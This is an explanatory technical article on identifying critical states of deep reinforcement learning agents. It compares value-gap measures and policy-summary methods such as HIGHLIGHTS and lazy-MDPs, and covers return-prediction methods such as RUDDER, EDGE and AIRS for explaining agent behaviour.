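# Finding the critical states of reinforcement learning agents, and using them to explain, attack and repair

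## What makes a state critical

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the *agent* learns by trial and error how to act in an *environment*, which may be a game or physical surroundings. At each time step the agent receives the environment's current *state*, takes an *action* and collects a numerical *reward*. Training adjusts the agent to make its total reward as large as possible. In deep reinforcement learning a neural network picks the actions, and a person can learn very little about why the agent acts as it does by looking at the network.

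A trained agent may act hundreds or thousands of times during a task, and many of those actions hardly affect the outcome. A *critical state* is one in which the agent's action has a large effect on the outcome. Most methods for finding such states date from 2018 or later. They don't all define "a large effect" the same way, and two reasonable measures can rank the same states differently.

### The vocabulary, with Pong

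An agent playing Pong, the Atari version of table tennis, controls one of two paddles and tries to hit a ball past the other. The state is the position and motion of the ball and the paddles. The actions are to move the paddle up, move it down or leave it where it is. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Some policies always choose the same action in a given state, while others give each action a probability and pick one at random according to those probabilities. A complete run of the game is an *episode*, or trajectory.

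Pong pays +1 for a point won, −1 for a point lost and 0 at every other step. The *return* is the total reward of an episode. Usually it is a discounted total, in which later rewards count for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a point won a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point won now.

Papers on critical states often write "final reward" where they mean the return. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that learns to predict the return and assigns credit for it to the steps of an episode. It used the last reward for games that pay out only at the end and the sum of all rewards for the others. This choice affects how much each step matters. In a ball game, every missed ball lowers the return equally if the return is the number of points, but a miss at 20–3 makes almost no difference if the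 return is only a win or a loss.

The *value* of a state, V(s), is the average return the agent gets from that state onwards if it follows its policy. The *action value*, Q(s,a), is the average return it gets if it first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Both are averages because the environment and the agent may each behave partly at random.

When the ball in Pong has just left the agent's paddle, moving up and moving down have almost the same action value, because the agent has plenty of time to correct a mistake before the ball comes back. When the ball is about to arrive, one wrong move loses the point, so the action values differ widely. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) opens with this contrast. People seem to judge criticality in the same way. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*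 (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018), 72 participants saw six Pong positions and agreed that only two were critical, both with the ball close to the agent's paddle.

A critical state can come well before the reward. In Atari's Bowling, for instance, the score depends on how the agent aims. Once the ball is rolling, the agent can do nothing more to help, but the reward comes only when the pins fall.

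If states are ranked by how critical they are, a user can judge whether an agent is competent by watching a few moments, and a developer whose agent has failed can look for the mistake without going through thousands of steps. An attacker who can interfere only a few times can use the same ranking to choose the moments when interference does the most damage.

### Which pixels, or which moments?

Someone who watches an agent lose at Pong might ask why it moved up at a particular moment. This question is about one action, and answering it means finding which parts of the observation, here the screen, led the network to choose "up". Researchers usually do this with a saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels that most influenced the choice. Most of these techniques come from work on image classifiers, and they carry over easily because a policy network also turns an input into an output.

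The same person might instead ask why the agent lost. Critical-state methods address only this second question, which is about time steps. In *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Cheng, Yu and Xing call the pixel methods feature-level explanations and the time-step methods state-level explanations. *SPOTting the Future* (2026) still uses this division.

A saliency map cannot replace a ranking of time steps, or vice versa. When the ball is at the far end of the table, a saliency map may correctly show that the agent's move depended on the ball, even though the move made no difference. A ranking of time steps may show that step 412 decided the point, but not what on the screen misled the agent at that step. Grushin and colleagues suggest finding the few decisive moments first, then applying other explanation techniques to them.

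*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts 176 works that explain a policy as a whole, 90 that explain single actions and only 13 that explain a sequence of interactions. The survey attributes this imbalance to the influence of work on classifiers, which explains either a single decision or the whole model. A classifier has no episodes, so that work had no need for methods to explain them. Critical states are still a small subject, though the count of 13 probably understates the interest in them, since a summary built from critical states could also be counted as an explanation of the policy.

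### Three situations, three rankings

The phrase "a large effect on the return" doesn't specify what the agent's choice is compared with. Suppose an agent faces three separate situations, each with four possible actions, and always takes a best action.

| Situation | Action values | State value | Action gap (best minus worst) | Lazy gap (best minus average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10, 0 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 |
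| B | 8, 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 6 | 4.5 |
| C | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Each measure puts a different situation first. The order is C, A, B by state value; A, B, C by action gap; and B, A, C by lazy gap.

The ranking by state value differs from the others because it measures how good the agent's prospects are, not how much depends on its next action. C has the highest state value, yet the agent could take any action there without losing anything. Guo and colleagues nonetheless describe picking the steps with the highest value or action-value outputs as the most straightforward approach, and it became a standard baseline. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which trains a second network to randomise actions, compared its method with a ranking by V(s). It credited that ranking to Huang and colleagues (2018) and to *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018), which chooses clips to summarise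 an agent's behaviour. But both 2018 papers define importance as a gap between action values, which can be small where state value is high, as in C. A poor result for the state-value baseline therefore doesn't show that ranking by those gaps works poorly.

Amir and Amir use the action gap, which they took from Torrey and Taylor's earlier work on agents that teach other agents. In their example, a driver's choice between one city turning and the next makes little difference to the arrival time, but missing a motorway exit can cause a long delay. State A ranks first on this measure because one of its four actions loses everything. However, the other three are equally good, and a competent agent will never take the bad one. Amir and Amir acknowledge this problem, warning that the measure may make little sense where many actions are available, since agents never consider the worst ones.

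The lazy gap of a state is the value of its best action minus the expected value if a default policy makes the next move. The name comes from *Lazy-MDPs* (Jacq, Ferret and colleagues, 2022), which trains agents that can hand a decision over to a default policy. The simplest default picks actions uniformly at random, and the figures in the table use it. Huang and colleagues call a state critical when this gap exceeds a threshold. B has the largest lazy gap in the table because it has only one good action, which a random choice misses three times in four.

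Written that way, the gaps share one formula and differ only in the substitute. If the default policy always takes the worst action, the lazy gap becomes the action gap. If it always takes the second-best action, the result is 0 for A, 6 for B and 0 for C, so A no longer looks critical. Terms differ between papers. Jacq and colleagues use "action-gap" for best minus second-best and "importance advice" for best minus worst, which is called the action gap here. The right substitute depends on the reader's purpose rather than on the game. The action gap suits someone worried about the worst possible slip, and the lazy gap suits someone who wants to know where the agent's skill makes a difference.

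Other definitions measure how widely the action values spread. *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) uses their variance, and *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts their variability on a scale from 0 to 1. The variance is 18.75 for A, 6.75 for B and 0 for C, which is the same order as the action gap gives. But a situation with a single saving action can have the same variance as one with a single fatal action. For example, a situation with action values of 10, 0, 0 and 0 has the same variance as A, but its lazy gap is 7.5, while A's is 2.5.

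Huang and colleagues also offer a definition that needs no action values. A state is critical when the policy has low entropy there, meaning that it puts nearly all its probability on a few actions. If a policy divides its choices evenly among the best actions, this definition ranks B as most critical, then A, then C. But ordinary training can produce a policy that settles on one action everywhere, which makes every state count as critical, including C. Huang and colleagues trained their agents with an algorithm that encourages random choices where they lose little reward, and still found the action values more reliable.

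All of these measures concern a single move. Grushin and colleagues define criticality over a run of n moves, as the expected return if the agent follows its policy throughout minus the expected return if it acts at random for n steps and then resumes its policy. For n = 1 and an agent that takes a best action, this equals the lazy gap with a uniform default, which in A is 10 − 7.5 = 2.5. For larger n, the action values in the table are not enough, because they assume that the agent returns to its policy on the next step. When the ball is halfway across the table, a dozen bad moves in a row may do harm even though one would not. In the shooting game Beamrider, they found that a single random action usually had very little effect, while sixteen were usually enough to hurt the agent's performance.

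Under every measure here, which states are critical depends on the agent. An action value includes the effects of everything the agent will do afterwards, so a position from which a strong player recovers easily may be decisive for a weak one. The table lists true action values, which nobody has in practice. A network only estimates them, and a badly trained agent may have four nearly equal estimates for a situation like A.

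### What each family of methods needs

The most direct method is to use the agent's own value estimates. HIGHLIGHTS requires action values for the states that the agent passes through. The method of Huang and colleagues requires only the output of either the policy or the action-value function. The calculation takes little compute, so it can run while the agent is acting. Some agents learn action values, but others learn a policy and at most a state value. For those, Huang and colleagues suggest trying each action for one step and using the value of the state that follows, which also requires a simulator. Any errors in the agent's estimates carry over into the ranking of states.

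Methods that work from recorded episodes need much less access to the agent. EDGE uses only the states, actions and rewards of past episodes, not the value function or the policy network. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) also works from recordings. Such methods fit a model that predicts the return, then work out which time steps the prediction depends on. However, they can learn only from what the recordings contain. The survey by Cheng, Yu and Xing points out that the quality of the explanation depends on the quality of the recordings, and that these methods have trouble with states outside them.

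This problem is more severe in situation A if the agent never takes the fatal action there. In every recording that passes through A, the agent goes on to earn about 10, and the recordings would look the same if all four actions were worth 10. A model may learn from them that reaching A goes with a good result, but it can't learn that one of the four actions is fatal.

Methods that replace actions need an environment they can run, normally a simulator, and permission to query the policy by giving it a state and getting back an action. StateMask needs both, but it does not need the value function or access to the inside of the policy network. The procedure of Grushin and colleagues compares many continuations from the same moment, so it also needs a way to return to that moment. Either the simulator must be able to save and restore a state, or the environment must be deterministic, so that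 replaying the same actions from the start leads back to the same point. Grushin and colleagues say their method cannot estimate criticality if neither is possible.

These methods measure actual consequences instead of relying on the agent's estimates. However, they need many extra runs, and random actions are unsafe on a real road or in a real factory. Cheng, Wu and colleagues acknowledge the safety problem but reply that developers of such agents typically need a simulator for training anyway. An outsider who wants to examine or attack the agent, though, may have only recordings.

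## Choosing states to summarise an agent's behaviour

Someone deciding whether to use an agent could watch whole episodes, but most of the footage would be uneventful. Amir and Amir give the example of a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour. A *policy summary* is a small set of states or short clips shown in place of the full recording. Most methods for making one rank states by a gap between action values, though some instead choose states based on where the agent tends to go.

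### HIGHLIGHTS

HIGHLIGHTS runs the agent in a simulator and keeps a fixed number of clips. It scores each state by the action gap:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a) − minₐ Q(s,a)

Amir and Amir tried it on a version of Ms. Pac-Man in which a food pellet is worth 10 points and a power pellet 50. For a short time after eating a power pellet, Pac-Man can eat ghosts, which are worth 200 each. The gap is wide when a ghost is very close, because one move lets Pac-Man escape and another ends the game. It is also wide when a power pellet or an edible ghost is within reach.

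The budget was five clips of 40 states each, taken from 50 simulated games. The algorithm builds the summary while the agent plays:

1. At every step it computes I(s) from the agent's own action values.
2. While there are fewer than five clips, a state gets in whatever its score. After that it must beat the lowest score in the summary, and it replaces that clip.
3. The algorithm lets the agent take ten more steps and then saves the last 40 states, which are the chosen state, the 29 before it and the ten after it.
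4. No other state can enter until 50 steps after the chosen one, so clips from the same game don't overlap.

The surrounding states are there because a single action means little to a viewer who can't see what led up to it.

Working in one pass saves memory and lets the algorithm run during training, but it doesn't always find the five highest scores. The gap widens with each step as a ghost approaches. The algorithm saves a clip for the first state that scores higher than the lowest-scoring saved clip, then waits 50 steps, so it can't select the higher-scoring states that come just after. The clip will probably still show the escape, but it keeps the lower score of the state that triggered it, so a less important scene may replace it later. Amir and Amir note that the algorithm could easily work offline, and an offline version could search a finished recording for the highest-scoring states.

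A bigger problem is repetition, since all five clips may show narrow escapes if those have the widest gaps. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state only with the most similar state already in the summary, and replaces that state if the new one scores higher. Suppose the summary has four escapes scoring 300 each and one power pellet scoring 120, and the agent then makes another escape that scores 200. HIGHLIGHTS drops the power pellet, whereas HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the new escape with one of the old ones and rejects it. The variant needs a measure of distance between states, such as the Euclidean distance between lists of features. It doesn't guarantee variety, because a new kind of scene must still outscore the nearest clip.

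Later researchers have mostly kept HIGHLIGHTS and added to it. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) observes that the states with the widest gaps show an agent at its best, and adds other criteria for choosing moments. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combines the clips with a breakdown of each action's expected return by type of reward. *From Actions to Words* (2025) summarises policies in text but still uses HIGHLIGHTS clips as the baseline in its user study.

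### A measure borrowed from teaching

The action gap used in HIGHLIGHTS comes from research on agents that teach other agents. In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) had a trained agent watch a beginner and tell it what to do in at most n states. The simplest teacher gives advice in the first n states. Another gives advice only where the action gap reaches a threshold t, because some moves in a game can win or lose everything while others hardly matter. Torrey and Taylor credit the measure to Clouse (1996), who used it to estimate how confident a learner was. They computed it from the trained teacher's action values instead, which made it a better guide to how much a state mattered.

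Comparing against the worst action makes sense when teaching a beginner, who may well take it, but the trained agent in a summary almost never will.

Torrey and Taylor also tested a teacher that gave advice only when the beginner was about to choose wrongly. HIGHLIGHTS has no equivalent check. A wide gap means the choice matters a lot, but the viewer has to judge whether the agent chose well.

### A threshold on the lazy gap

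Huang and colleagues call a state critical if its lazy gap, with a uniformly random default, exceeds a threshold t. In symbols, the critical states are the set

C = { s : maxₐ Q(s,a) − (1/|A|) Σₐ Q(s,a) > t }

where |A| is the number of actions.

Huang and colleagues wanted people to compare the agent's critical states with their own idea of the task. A self-driving car's list might leave out stopping at a red light, include braking when the car in front is far away, or pair the right state with the wrong action. Any of these is a reason not to trust the car. Amir and Amir see it as a limitation that a weak agent may fail to recognise the states people consider important. Huang and colleagues treat that failure as useful evidence, provided the viewer knows the task well enough to notice it.

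The threshold is in units of return, so no single value suits every task. Even within one task, the same value may not suit every agent. Torrey and Taylor found that each of their teachers had its own range of gaps in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car rocks back and forth to climb a hill. Huang and colleagues therefore used a relative cut-off in their driving experiment. They recorded 10,000 time steps, kept the 10% with the largest lazy gaps, grouped those 1,000 states into ten clusters and showed the most critical state from each. They clustered on the output of the policy network's last hidden layer, so two states counted as similar if the network represented them similarly.

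A relative cut-off always returns 1,000 states, even for an agent whose choices hardly matter anywhere, whereas a fixed threshold t could return none. The clustering also makes omissions hard to interpret. If no red light appears among the ten pictures, the agent may not treat red lights as critical, or red lights may have been in the same cluster as a higher-scoring state.

Huang and colleagues' other definition, based on the policy's entropy, can also mislead. Their training algorithm, soft actor-critic, rewarded randomness, so a policy could exploit features of the environment to look more random than it was. They give the example of action clipping, where the environment reduces any action beyond a limit to that limit. A policy can spread its probability over many steering commands past the limit, which gives it high entropy even though they all turn the wheel equally far.

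### Making the agent pay to act

Jacq and colleagues build the choice of states into training. The standard description of a reinforcement learning task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which specifies the states, the actions, the rewards and the chances of moving from one state to another. A *lazy-MDP* adds a lazy action, which lets a default policy choose the move. The agent receives a fixed penalty η for any other action. A lazy-MDP is still an MDP, so ordinary training algorithms work on it unchanged.

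Jacq and colleagues prove that the best policy in a lazy-MDP takes control only where the lazy gap is larger than η. The action values in this gap assume that the agent will continue to be lazy wherever that gives a higher return, and they include the penalties it will incur later. If the action values in the three situations described earlier were calculated this way, an agent with a penalty of η = 3 would take control only in B.

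The penalty η has to fall within a certain range. If it is at least as large as the largest lazy gap under the default policy's own action values, the agent never takes control, and below a lower limit it takes control everywhere. In the grid world Key-Door-Treasure, the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a treasure, which gives the only reward. With a random default policy, raising η from 0.008 to 0.05 meant that the agent took control only to move between rooms and near the treasure. Jacq and colleagues then added an apple worth a small reward to tempt the agent away from the treasure. The agent learned the best route with η = 0.03 but never took control with η = 0.05.

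The default policy matters as much as the penalty. In another grid world, the agent crosses three rivers by bridge, losing 100 for falling in and gaining 1 for reaching the goal. Jacq and colleagues chose a default policy that played perfectly except on the bridges, where it moved at random. The lazy gap was positive only on the bridges. It therefore shows where that particular default policy is not good enough, whereas with a uniformly random default it comes closer to showing where skill matters in the task as a whole.

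On Atari games, with random actions as the default, the agents took control at sensible moments. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, the agent took control just before the ball reached the paddle. In Gravitar, some agents scored almost as much as a standard agent while controlling fewer than 10% of the steps. In Zaxxon, some scored about 80% as much while controlling under 30%. These scores are averages over only three training runs, but they are good evidence that random play is harmless for much of those games.

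However, this procedure trains a new agent. An agent trained with random moves may play differently from one that always chooses its own, so its moments of control don't explain an existing agent. For an existing agent, one can compute the lazy gap from its action values, as Huang and colleagues do, but those values hold only if the agent makes every later move itself.

That assumption changes which states stand out. Consider a grid world with a reward of 1 at the goal, a discount factor of 0.99 and an agent that takes the shortest route. A wrong step moves the agent one square away from the goal instead of one square closer, so it adds two steps to the route wherever it happens. The action gap is about 0.017 fifteen steps from the goal and about 0.019 five steps away, whether or not the square is a doorway. Jacq and colleagues found the same pattern in Key-Door-Treasure, where the best-minus-worst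 measure depended mostly on closeness to the reward, while their lazy gap singled out the key, the doors and the treasure. This is probably because a lazy agent moves at random most of the time, so if it misses a doorway it may wander for a long time before it gets another chance to go through.

### Choosing states by where the agent is heading

A selection method can also pick out doorways without using value estimates. Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, choose states from the paths that an agent's policy tends to follow. They give each step from state s to state s′ a length of −log f(s,s′), where f(s,s′) is the probability that the agent goes from s to s′ in one step. Adding these lengths along a path corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the shortest path between two states is also the most likely.

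The method then divides the states into groups, called *meta-states*. It puts states together if likely paths connect them, and tends to include a state in a group if many paths out of the group run through it. Within each group it looks for *strategic states*, using the count

C(s,Φ) = the number of most-likely paths from states in group Φ to states outside Φ that pass through s

A second term favours strategic states that are far apart. The algorithm picks them one at a time. In their experiments, Luss and colleagues stopped adding states when the next one would improve the total by less than 10%.

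In Four Rooms, an 11-by-11 grid with doors between the rooms, the groups matched the rooms almost exactly and the strategic states were the doors. In the two rooms next to the goal room, the method first picked the door into the goal room. Earlier work found such bottlenecks from random walks, so they were a property of the map, whereas these strategic states depend on the agent. In a small version of Pac-Man, Luss and colleagues trained one agent to eat food and another to hunt the ghost, and the two had different strategic states.

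A strategic state may not be critical in the sense used so far, since an agent in a doorway may lose very little by making a wrong move. Luss and colleagues acknowledge that clips chosen by value gap can give people an idea of what a policy does, but they object that the states with the widest gaps may not be the ones the agent is aiming for. Strategic states are therefore suited to showing a viewer where the agent is going, and critical states to showing which choice mattered.

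Counting paths requires the probability of moving between every pair of states, which is impractical to compute in a large game. Luss and colleagues therefore considered only states within six or eight moves of a starting point. With five possible actions, eight moves allow up to 390,625 sequences, although many lead to the same state. The explanation covers only the next few moves, so it can't be used to find the step that decided a long episode.

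Another approach chooses examples by what a viewer can infer from them. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) contrasts heuristics such as HIGHLIGHTS with *machine teaching*, which looks for examples that would let an observer work out the agent's reward function. A summary built this way may include a routine moment because it reveals something about the reward function, even if a mistake there would have no consequences.

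Two papers from 2026 also describe behaviour by its paths, for agents built on language models. *Taxi* (2026) studies agents that check flagged code. It sorts their steps into behaviours, such as reading code or recovering from an error, then graphs which behaviour follows which and highlights the transitions distinctive to each agent. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) fits a simple state machine to recorded runs and scores each state by how much worse the machine fits without it. In one set of software-engineering runs, the state for system text accounted for 1.9% of visits, but removing it ruined the fit completely. The score measures how important a state is for describing the runs, so a state that every run must pass through can score highly even if no choice there affects the result.

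### Where value gaps mislead

The action gap depends on the estimated value of the worst action in a state. Such estimates are the most likely to be wrong, because a trained agent rarely takes the worst action and so has little experience to correct them. Amir and Amir suspected that inaccurate values made the summaries of their less-trained Pac-Man agents less useful, and suggested combining importance scores from several agents.

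Random errors in the estimates also widen the gap. Suppose four actions are equally good, but each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point. The true gap is zero, but the estimated gap between the best and worst actions averages about 2.1 points, because the highest estimate is probably too high and the lowest too low. With 18 actions, the full set on an Atari console, the average is about 3.6 points. Comparing the best action with the average one halves this effect.

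The highest-ranked states can also be near-duplicates. Two consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical, so a network usually gives them similar action values. If a ball is approaching the paddle, the gap may be wide for a dozen steps in a row, and the ten highest-ranked steps may all belong to one shot. The 50-step wait in HIGHLIGHTS and the clustering of Huang and colleagues keep such repeats out of a summary. But a developer trying to repair the agent needs to know which of the dozen steps contained the mistake, and neither method identifies it.

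*I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents often have the same important states and may act alike in them, so their HIGHLIGHTS summaries may look similar even if one agent is much better than the other. To compare agents, the paper summarises their disagreements instead.

Continuous actions, such as steering angles, cannot be listed and searched for the best and worst, so Huang and colleagues divided the steering range into 200 steps. Two controls divided as finely would give 40,000 combinations, and three would give eight million. The result also depends on the limits the designer sets. Allowing sharper turns makes the worst action worse and lowers the average, which widens the gap between the best action and each of them, even if the agent drives exactly as before.

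Finally, the action values may be unavailable, either because the agent never learned them or because its owner keeps the network private. Luss and colleagues left HIGHLIGHTS out of their comparison, citing its need for action values.

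## Predicting the return and crediting the steps

Someone who has only recordings of an agent, and so can't compute a gap between action values, can train a network to predict the return and then look for the time steps that the prediction depends on. Most of the research has focused on identifying those steps correctly. Determining whether they also caused the result is a separate and harder problem.

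### Credit for a change in the prediction

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, wanted to speed up training, not to explain agents. When a reward arrives long after the action that earned it, ordinary training is slow to connect the two. RUDDER moves the reward to the steps that earned it. It uses a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. The LSTM predicts the return of the whole episode at every step, and each step is worth the change in that prediction:

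credit at step t = prediction after step t − prediction after step t − 1

Suppose the predicted chance of winning a rally in Pong is 0.5, rises to 0.8 when the agent hits a sharp return, and drops to 0.1 when the opponent hits an even sharper one. The two shots get credits of +0.3 and −0.7, and the steps between them, where the prediction doesn't change, get zero.

The predictor may still credit the wrong step. If the final state includes the score, a network can predict the return from that state alone and ignore the action that won the point. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away". To prevent it, they give the network the differences between consecutive steps, so that an event is visible only when it happens. On Atari games, they used the difference between two frames together with the current frame.

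They prove that moving the reward in this way never changes which policies are best, even if the credits are inaccurate. They also derive the ideal credit. For a task that pays only at the end, without discounting, it is on average the difference between two consecutive action values, which can be split into two parts:

Q(sₜ,aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁,aₜ₋₁) = [Q(sₜ,aₜ) − V(sₜ)] + [V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁,aₜ₋₁)]

The first bracket is how much better the chosen action is than the agent's average choice in that state. The second is how much better or worse the new state is than expected, which depends on chance or on an opponent. If an agent always takes the same action in a given state, the first bracket is always zero, and even a perfect predictor would assign credit only for luck and the opponent's moves. In situation A from the earlier table, where one action in four is fatal, an agent that reliably avoids the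 fatal action would get no credit for doing so. This matters a lot when explaining a trained agent with a fixed policy, but little during training, because a learning agent tries different actions.

The experiments measured learning speed. In one artificial task, only the first two of 20 moves affected the return, and the best pair lost 50 points immediately but gained 150 at the end. RUDDER learned this task much faster than the standard methods. Across 52 Atari games, its final average score was higher than the baseline's in 29 and lower in 23, and its gains were clearest where rewards came late. In Bowling, it moved the reward from the end of the episode to the actions that steered the ball. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that LSTMs have trouble with very long sequences, and they cut the Atari episodes into chunks of 500 frames.

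Faster learning is weak evidence that the credits are right. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several successors to RUDDER, including IRCR, which divides the return equally among all the steps of an episode. This can be a workable training signal even though it doesn't rank the steps.

### Reading an ordinary predictor

Another option is to train a recurrent network to predict the return and then apply the saliency methods described earlier to time steps instead of pixels. The simplest method, the gradient, measures how much the prediction would change if the input at one step changed slightly. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a path from a neutral input to the real one, and SmoothGrad averages it over copies of the input with added noise.

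A plain gradient can miss a decisive step. If the predictor already predicts a win with certainty, a slight change to any single step may not change the prediction. Arjona-Medina and colleagues object to gradients because they measure the effect of a small change to a step, not how much the step contributed. Recurrent networks also suffer from vanishing saliency, in which the gradient fades as it passes back through many steps. *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) proposes giving the network all the inputs so far at every step, instead of only the current one.

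Guo and colleagues used that network for the saliency baseline in their tests of EDGE. On Pong, they found that it predicted a win every time, and its predictions were correct in only 88.9% of test episodes. Its gradients couldn't explain a loss, because the network had predicted a win. Saliency's poor results on Pong may therefore be due more to this predictor than to saliency methods in general.

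An attention layer gives each step a weight, and the rest of the network uses the weighted steps to make its prediction. The weights alone don't measure each step's importance because they leave out what the later layers do, so a network with attention may still need a separate explanation method. Suppose step 40 has a weight of 0.9 and step 90 has a weight of 0.1. If the later layers multiply the first by 0.1 and the second by 5, step 40 contributes 0.09 and step 90 contributes 0.5. In a recurrent network, the information stored at step 90 may also come from an event at step 40.

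Researchers who study networks that process text disagree about whether attention weights explain a prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights often didn't correlate with gradient-based importance, and that very different weights could give the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test must consider the whole model. The alternative weights they constructed did badly on a simple diagnostic test, so the existence of such weights didn't prove attention useless. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that anyone who wants faithful importance scores should use saliency methods, which exist for that purpose. Ranking time steps requires faithful scores, so Wiegreffe and Pinter's defence gives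 little support to using attention here.

### EDGE: a predictor with readable weights

Guo and colleagues put the interpretable part of their network, EDGE, at the end instead of the beginning. Complicated layers first reduce each time step to a single number, and a linear formula then combines those numbers into a prediction. Because the formula comes last, no later layer can change what its weights mean.

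A recurrent encoder first reads the state and action at each step and produces a short list of numbers, hₜ, that describes the episode so far. The list has four numbers in Pong and eight in the two simulated-robot games. A small network then turns the final step's list into e, a description of the whole episode.

The next part is a *Gaussian process*, a method for fitting a function without choosing its formula in advance. It requires a *kernel*, which measures how similar two inputs are, and it assumes that similar inputs have similar outputs. EDGE uses a standard kernel:

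k(x,x′) = exp(−½ (x − x′)ᵀ Θ (x − x′))

This equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The matrix Θ, which EDGE learns, sets how quickly it falls. EDGE adds two such kernels:

k = αₜ² k_step(h,h′) + αₑ² k_episode(e,e′)

The step kernel compares individual moments, so two similar shots in different games get similar outputs. The episode kernel compares whole games. The numbers αₜ and αₑ control how much each kernel counts. Guo and colleagues included the episode kernel because episodes from one agent resemble each other, but ordinary recurrent predictors treat every episode separately.

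The Gaussian process gives each step t an output fₜ. A linear layer then predicts the return y:

y = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T + noise

The weights w₁ to w_T are the importance scores. If the return is only a win or a loss, the model has one set of weights for each result and converts the two totals into probabilities. A penalty on the size of the weights pushes many of them towards zero, which keeps the list of important steps short.

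An exact fit of a Gaussian process requires comparing every step in the data with every other step. The Pong data had 21,500 training episodes of 200 steps, or 4.3 million steps, so the table of comparisons would have about 18 trillion entries. EDGE instead learns a small set of representative points, called *inducing points*, and compares every step with those. It used 100 for Pong and 600 for the robot games.

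The remaining problem is how to train all the parts together. The natural aim is to make the observed results as probable as possible, but calculating that probability means averaging over every function the Gaussian process allows, which is impractical. EDGE maximises a quantity that can never exceed the logarithm of the probability, the *evidence lower bound*:

log p(y) ≥ E[log p(y|f)] − KL[q(u) ‖ p(u)]

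The first term on the right rewards accurate predictions. In the second term, u is the set of outputs at the inducing points, p(u) is the distribution assumed for them before fitting the data, and q(u) is the distribution estimated afterwards. KL measures how much q(u) differs from p(u), so the term penalises an estimate that departs further from the assumptions than the data justify. For games that end in a win or a loss, EDGE estimates the first term by drawing random samples of f.

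The trained model correctly predicted 99.9% of the Pong test results and more than 99% in both robot games. A recurrent network with attention also reached 99.9% on Pong, so prediction accuracy doesn't show which of the two ranks the steps better.

The weights are also harder to interpret than they look from the linear formula. In a given episode, step t contributes wₜfₜ, so a step with a large weight contributes little if its output is close to zero. fₜ also depends on hₜ, which the encoder computes from everything up to step t, so a large weight at step 150 may reflect a mistake at step 90 that h₁₅₀ still carries information about.

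The episode kernel causes a further problem because it compares only whole episodes. Its part of the output is the same at every step of an episode, so its contribution depends only on the sum of the weights, not on how they are divided among the steps. Guo and colleagues found that in Pong and in one of the robot games, the episode kernel separated episodes into two clusters, wins and losses. If that kernel is enough to predict the winner, the results alone may do little to determine which steps get the weight.

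### From one ranking to a ranking per episode

EDGE learns one weight for each time index, so step 150 has the same weight in every game. The ranking is therefore a *global* explanation, a summary of when this agent's games tend to be decided. That can be useful if episodes start alike and develop at the same pace. But if the agent makes its fatal mistake at step 60 in one game and at step 140 in another, the same ranking can't put the right step first in both.

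Long episodes make this worse. An episode of 10,000 steps needs 10,000 weights, and two games can drift further out of alignment over more steps. Guo and colleagues also padded shorter episodes to give all episodes of a game the same length, so a late time index may fall on a decisive moment in one game and on padding in another. If an agent's losses tend to be short, a predictor could even use the padding to identify them.

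To explain a single game, Guo and colleagues start from the steps with the highest global weights and use the step kernel to find other steps in that game that correlate strongly with them. These correlations were concentrated in the last few steps of lost games and more spread out in won games. The method adds detail but still depends on the starting steps, because if a globally important step falls in a quiet moment of a particular game, the steps correlated with it may be quiet too.

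They also tried a version of EDGE in which a small network computes new weights for every episode. It was less stable and did slightly worse in their test of replacing actions at the selected steps. They suspect it did worse because its predictions were less accurate and its weights explained the predictor less well. The standard version had a perfect stability score, but only because its weights are the same for every episode, so a small disturbance to an episode can't change them.

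Yu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *AIRS*, designed a method to explain individual episodes. They work on security applications, where an analyst usually wants to know why one particular run failed. A recurrent network turns the sequence of states into a sequence x₀ to x_T, and two further networks, θ and g, produce the prediction:

r = θ(x₀)·g(x₀) + … + θ(x_T)·g(x_T) + b

Here r is the return and b is a constant. The importance of a step is the absolute value of θ(xₜ), which can differ between episodes. An added penalty encourages similar episodes to have similar weights.

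AIRS also filters the steps. It calculates how strongly the state at each time index correlates with the return across the training episodes, and discards the indices with the weakest correlations. This brings back some dependence on alignment, since a step that matters in one unusual episode may be discarded because its index rarely matters in others.

The scores have a weakness similar to EDGE's because they leave out g. A step with θ = 4 and g = 0.5 and a step with θ = 0.5 and g = 4 both contribute 2 to the prediction, yet the first counts as eight times as important. The stability penalty limits how freely θ can vary, but θ still doesn't measure a step's contribution.

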